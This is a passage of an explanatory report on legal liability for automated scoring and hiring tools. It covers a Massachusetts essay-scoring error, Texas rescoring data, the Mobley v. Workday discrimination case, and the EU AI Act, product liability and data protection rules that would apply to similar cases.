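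No penalty or change to Cognia's contract seems to have followed. By contrast, after more than 8,000 Minnesota high school students were wrongly told in 2000 that they had failed a state exam, the contractor, NCS Pearson, had to pay a $7 million settlement, according to Education Week (2006). Harm was easier to show in that case because the students had already received the wrong results. In Massachusetts, the early correction prevented that harm for most families, and probably also prevented a claim against Cognia.

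Still, a state could require more in its contracts without waiting for harm. It could require a public explanation of any fault, a second reading of a random sample of essays with both scores recorded, and a check of each batch's score distribution before results go to schools. These demands are modest for exam scoring, which EU law classes as a high-risk use of AI.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026, Massachusetts responded to feedback by giving families preliminary English results earlier than before. More people can now question a score before it becomes final, but a parent who sees only a number has little basis for doing so.

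In 2027, students in grades 3 to 5 will answer shorter questions worth five points instead of writing essays, according to Massachusetts DESE's *MCAS Grades 3–8 English Language Arts (ELA) Assessment Anticipated New Test Designs* (2026). The department does not present this change as a response to the scoring error. If PEG scores the new answers, it will need new models, because each of its models works for only one question.

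Other states have continued with automated scoring. New Jersey held new tests in April and May 2026. The newsletter ClassCloud reports that the state's contractor expected a machine to score about 75% of essay responses, and that machines alone scored about 90% the year before, so the human share may have grown. New Zealand uses people more heavily. Its exam authority, NZQA, had people mark more than 20,000 responses in one round of tests in 2025, including every response for which the program's confidence was low.

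Texas schools asked for 64,489 rescores of written answers in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier. Human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Texas Tribune. Computers had originally given 58% of the raised scores and people 42%.

Since people review only about a quarter of the scores in Texas, human scores were about twice as likely as machine scores to go up after a challenge. This does not show that machine scoring is more accurate, because people review the harder answers and schools choose which scores to challenge.

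In Massachusetts, one school's report led to a statewide search for the same fault, which benefited students in 145 districts. The Texas process corrects only the scores that a school challenges, so scoring errors remain for students at schools that don't ask.

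## Liability for an automated screening tool: Mobley v. Workday and EU law

A Texas school that challenges an essay score knows the score, but rejected job applicants usually don't know whether software rated them, which makes it hard to prove that a rating was unfair. *Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known attempt to prove such unfairness in a US court. Derek Mobley accuses the software company Workday of screening out applicants because of their race, age or disability. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. So far the judge has mainly decided who may sue, whom they may sue and on what legal theory.

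### What Mobley alleges

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out Mobley's account. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and has been rejected every time. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and approximate age. Some employers also required personality tests, on which he says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse.

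In one case Mobley applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. The timing suggests that a program rejected him, but it doesn't show which one. A simple filter the employer had set up, such as a required qualification, could have caused the same rejection.

Mobley's main legal theory is disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. He has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

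A long run of rejections is weak proof of this. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers. If every application had the same chance of an offer, the chance that 100 in a row would fail is:

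(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ = about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,700

If the 356 million applications had come from people who each sent 100, about 1,300 of them would have received no offers by chance alone. Real applicants differ in their prospects, so the number would be higher. Mobley's record was enough for the suit to proceed because the judge had to assume at that stage that his allegations were true. To win, he needs a comparison between groups of applicants.

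### The vendor as the employers' agent

Workday argued that US discrimination laws did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in July 2024. The federal laws on race, age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A company that takes over a traditional function from an employer, such as rejecting applicants, can be liable in its own right. Lin found nothing in the laws that treats a function differently because software performs it.

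At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that the employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the design. Lin concluded that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable in such a case.

The theory does not cover every software vendor. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

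Lin dismissed Mobley's other main theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and of aiding and abetting under California law. Employers cannot avoid liability by delegating their hiring, so the ruling means that both they and Workday could be liable if Mobley proves his account.

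### The age collective and later rulings

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. Much of the argument was about Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

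Workday replied that it does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin answered that a tool can take part in a decision even if it cannot reject applicants by itself. In her view, the whole group shared one question, whether the system puts applicants over 40 at a disadvantage. The standard of proof at this stage is low, and the only direct consequence of her ruling was that the plaintiffs could notify other applicants. In July 2025 Lin confirmed that the collective also included applicants processed by tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought.

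The federal government's position changed during the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still rely on the theory but can expect less help from the government.

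In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age law protects job applicants, not only existing employees, against disparate impact. According to HR Dive, Workday had pointed out that Congress tried and failed to add applicants to the law. Lin also dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little. The age ruling could still matter on appeal, because two federal appeals courts in other regions have read the law the opposite way. According to Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends.

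In June 2026, Lin allowed the California claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, which was enough of a connection to the state. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so Workday's liability does not depend on that of its customers. Lin dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because both were added without the court's permission.

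### Workday's defence

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class action can cover people who have not chosen to join, so it could be far larger than the age collective. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday's arguments concern who makes the decisions, who was scored and what the statistics show.

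Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says its customers turn on and configure the AI features, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson also says the tools assess only job qualifications.

How much control recruiters have depends on how they use the ratings. If 400 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 40 applications rated "strong", the recruiter has formally rejected the other 360, but the ratings determined that nobody read them. The filings don't show how common this is.

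Workday also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says applicants reported the same outcomes from both groups, either rejection or silence. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who relies on rejections alone, but it doesn't show whether the tools made older applicants fail more often, because most applications fail with or without AI.

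The plaintiffs' most serious problem may be their statistical evidence. According to Workday, their expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Those data cannot show that the tools are fair to older applicants either. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. But Law360 reports that in June 2026 Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot check this claim against them.

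Workday's last argument is that a court could assess its role only job by job. Here is an invented example of why the mix of jobs matters:

| Job | Under 40, rated "strong" | 40 and over, rated "strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Director | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Both | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The tool rates both age groups equally within each job. The combined figures make it look heavily biased because most older applicants applied for the job where few people get a high rating. A fair analysis must therefore compare applicants for the same job. But a statistician can do that for thousands of jobs and combine the results, so the variety of jobs does not by itself require thousands of separate trials.

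Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. She must also decide whether the plaintiffs' lawyers can represent such a large group. She expressed doubt about this in January 2026, saying evidence indicated that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

### The same facts under the EU's AI Act

Suppose an applicant in Germany has Mobley's experience after the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The *EU AI Act Update* (2026) from Orrick, a law firm that has represented Workday in the Mobley case, calls them developers and users.

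Under the EU AI Act, Workday would be the provider and the employer would be the deployer. Each has its own duties, so the applicant's lawyers would not have to argue that Workday is the employer's agent. Workday says two different companies built the features at issue in the California case, but it would still be the provider of any feature it sold under its own name.

The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, because it can affect people's livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are excepted, and a vendor might claim this exception for a tool that matches skills. But the exception never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of how well a person is likely to perform at work. A tool that rates a candidate "low" for a job probably profiles the candidate. A provider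 that claims the exception must document its reasons and register the system. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk classification in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

A high-risk system must automatically record events while it runs, and both companies must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Such logs could help settle a dispute in the California case, where Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the suit. But the Act does not clearly require a record of every rating. Six months is also short for a discrimination case, since Mobley's 2023 suit includes applications from 2017.

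Both companies have human oversight duties. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and must help that person stay alert to automation bias. The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A recruiter who never opens applications rated "low" would struggle to meet that standard, even with formal authority.

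Both companies must also monitor the system in use. The employer follows the provider's instructions, reports risks and suspends use if necessary. The provider runs a monitoring system across its customers, which may reveal a disparity among two million applicants that would be too small to notice among one employer's 200. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

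Monitoring for racial bias requires data on race, which EU privacy law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets deployers as well as providers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Health data, which would be relevant to a disability claim, are restricted in the same way. Age data are not, so a vendor would have less excuse under EU law for lacking the age data missing in the California case.

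A company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The fine goes to the state. An applicant can complain to the authorities, but the Act provides no compensation.

### When the high-risk duties start

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the "digital omnibus" on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. It attributes the compliance burden to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

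- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including employment and education.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A screening tool on the market before December 2027 will generally be exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Vendors update their software often, so the exemption may not last long, but to keep it they will have a reason to describe each change as minor.

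The Act also gives people a right to ask the deployer how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affected them. This right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the list of high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether applicants can rely on it yet.

Most AI in the medicines life cycle is not high-risk under the AI Act. A camera that inspects vials, a program that sorts side-effect reports and a model that adjudicates heart attacks in a trial are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and none is normally a medical device. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. Software that diagnoses patients can be high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A drug company will therefore have more duties under the Act for a program that screens job applicants than for a camera that inspects vials, although the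 camera remains subject to manufacturing rules, which may be stricter.

### Is a lost job damage from a defective product?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A screening tool sold as a cloud service is therefore covered, but the directive compensates only certain kinds of damage:

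| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An applicant loses a job and its salary | No |
| A tool discriminates against an applicant | Not by itself |
| A rejection causes a medically recognised depression | Possibly |
| A cracked vial gives a patient an infection | Yes |
| The patient loses wages while ill | Yes, as a result of the injury |

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble lists pure economic loss and discrimination among the harms that do not by themselves trigger liability. Mobley's main complaint would therefore fail for lack of a covered harm, even if he could prove that the software was biased. A pupil's claim over a wrong essay score would fail for the same reason.

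A claim for depression would be difficult. The applicant would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the illness. Causation would be especially hard to prove for someone who already had depression, as Mobley did. A successful claim would cover treatment and income lost through illness, but not the salary of the job the applicant did not get.

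The patient with the infection is in a much better position. The cracked vial is itself a defective product, so the patient can claim from the drug's manufacturer without mentioning the camera that missed the crack. The patient can also claim from the camera's supplier, but this is harder because one missed crack does not prove that the software was defective.

The directive's rules on evidence would help with that claim. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the camera was defective in any of three situations:

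- The supplier does not disclose the evidence.
- The camera breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The camera obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

The court must also presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The supplier can rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that the crack appeared after inspection.

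An applicant would benefit at least as much from such rules. The European Commission proposed similar ones in its 2022 AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a company's fault and the AI's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The new product rules do not fill the gap this left for applicants.

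### Where a rejected applicant could claim in Europe

EU equality law prohibits discrimination in recruitment on grounds including race, age and disability, and it covers indirect discrimination, the rough equivalent of disparate impact. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Those facts are hard for applicants to get. In *Meister*, a 2012 case about a German company that had twice rejected a software developer, the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could count a refusal to provide any information against the employer.

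Compensation depends on national law. In Germany, an applicant normally has two months to claim, and compensation for the discrimination itself is limited to three months' salary if the applicant would not have got the job anyway. Few people would sue over a single AI rating for that amount. The German claim is against the employer, so the legal theory on which the California case against Workday is proceeding may give applicants a more direct claim against a vendor than European equality law does.

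The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another route to liability, because it restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a "low" rating could be an automated decision even if a recruiter sends the rejection. This would weaken the defence that customers keep full control.

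The GDPR allows compensation for financial loss and for distress, but the applicant must prove that a breach caused actual damage. A vendor that handles data only on an employer's instructions is liable only if it ignored those instructions or broke its own duties under the regulation, so the employer is again easier to sue.

### What a contract can and cannot shift

A vendor and its customer can agree on who pays for a claim, but their contract cannot reduce the rights of an applicant or patient who is not a party to it. The Product Liability Directive explicitly forbids companies to use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. US discrimination law holds employers liable for hiring they delegate, much as the FDA holds a drug's owner responsible for its contractors' work.

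Suppose a patient suffers €1 million of damage, and a court holds both the drug's manufacturer and the camera's supplier liable. The patient can collect the full amount from either company. The contract between the companies limits the supplier's share to €100,000 and requires the manufacturer to reimburse anything above that. If the patient collects the full amount from the supplier, the supplier can recover €900,000 from the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer is insolvent, the supplier bears the whole loss.

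US courts may also refuse to enforce such an arrangement. In 2010 a federal appeals court barred a property developer from passing the full cost of breaching disability access laws to its architect, because that would have weakened the developer's incentive to comply. That case was about buildings, and other courts may treat hiring software differently. An employer without a contract may be in a worse position. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer that had paid for sex discrimination had no federal right to make the unions involved share the cost.

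Under the AI Act, a company's role depends mainly on what it does. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the contract calls it a customer. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to give the new provider information, but Steptoe notes an exception if the supplier has expressly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores that prohibition could have all of a provider's duties and little of the information needed to meet them.

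A contract can also secure evidence before a dispute arises. An employer could require the vendor to keep each rating and the software version that produced it until the deadline for lawsuits has passed, and to share bias test results. The vendor could require the employer to record whether recruiters read low-rated applications. With such records for Mobley's 100 applications, the parties would at least know which ones Workday's AI had rated and whether a person had read them.
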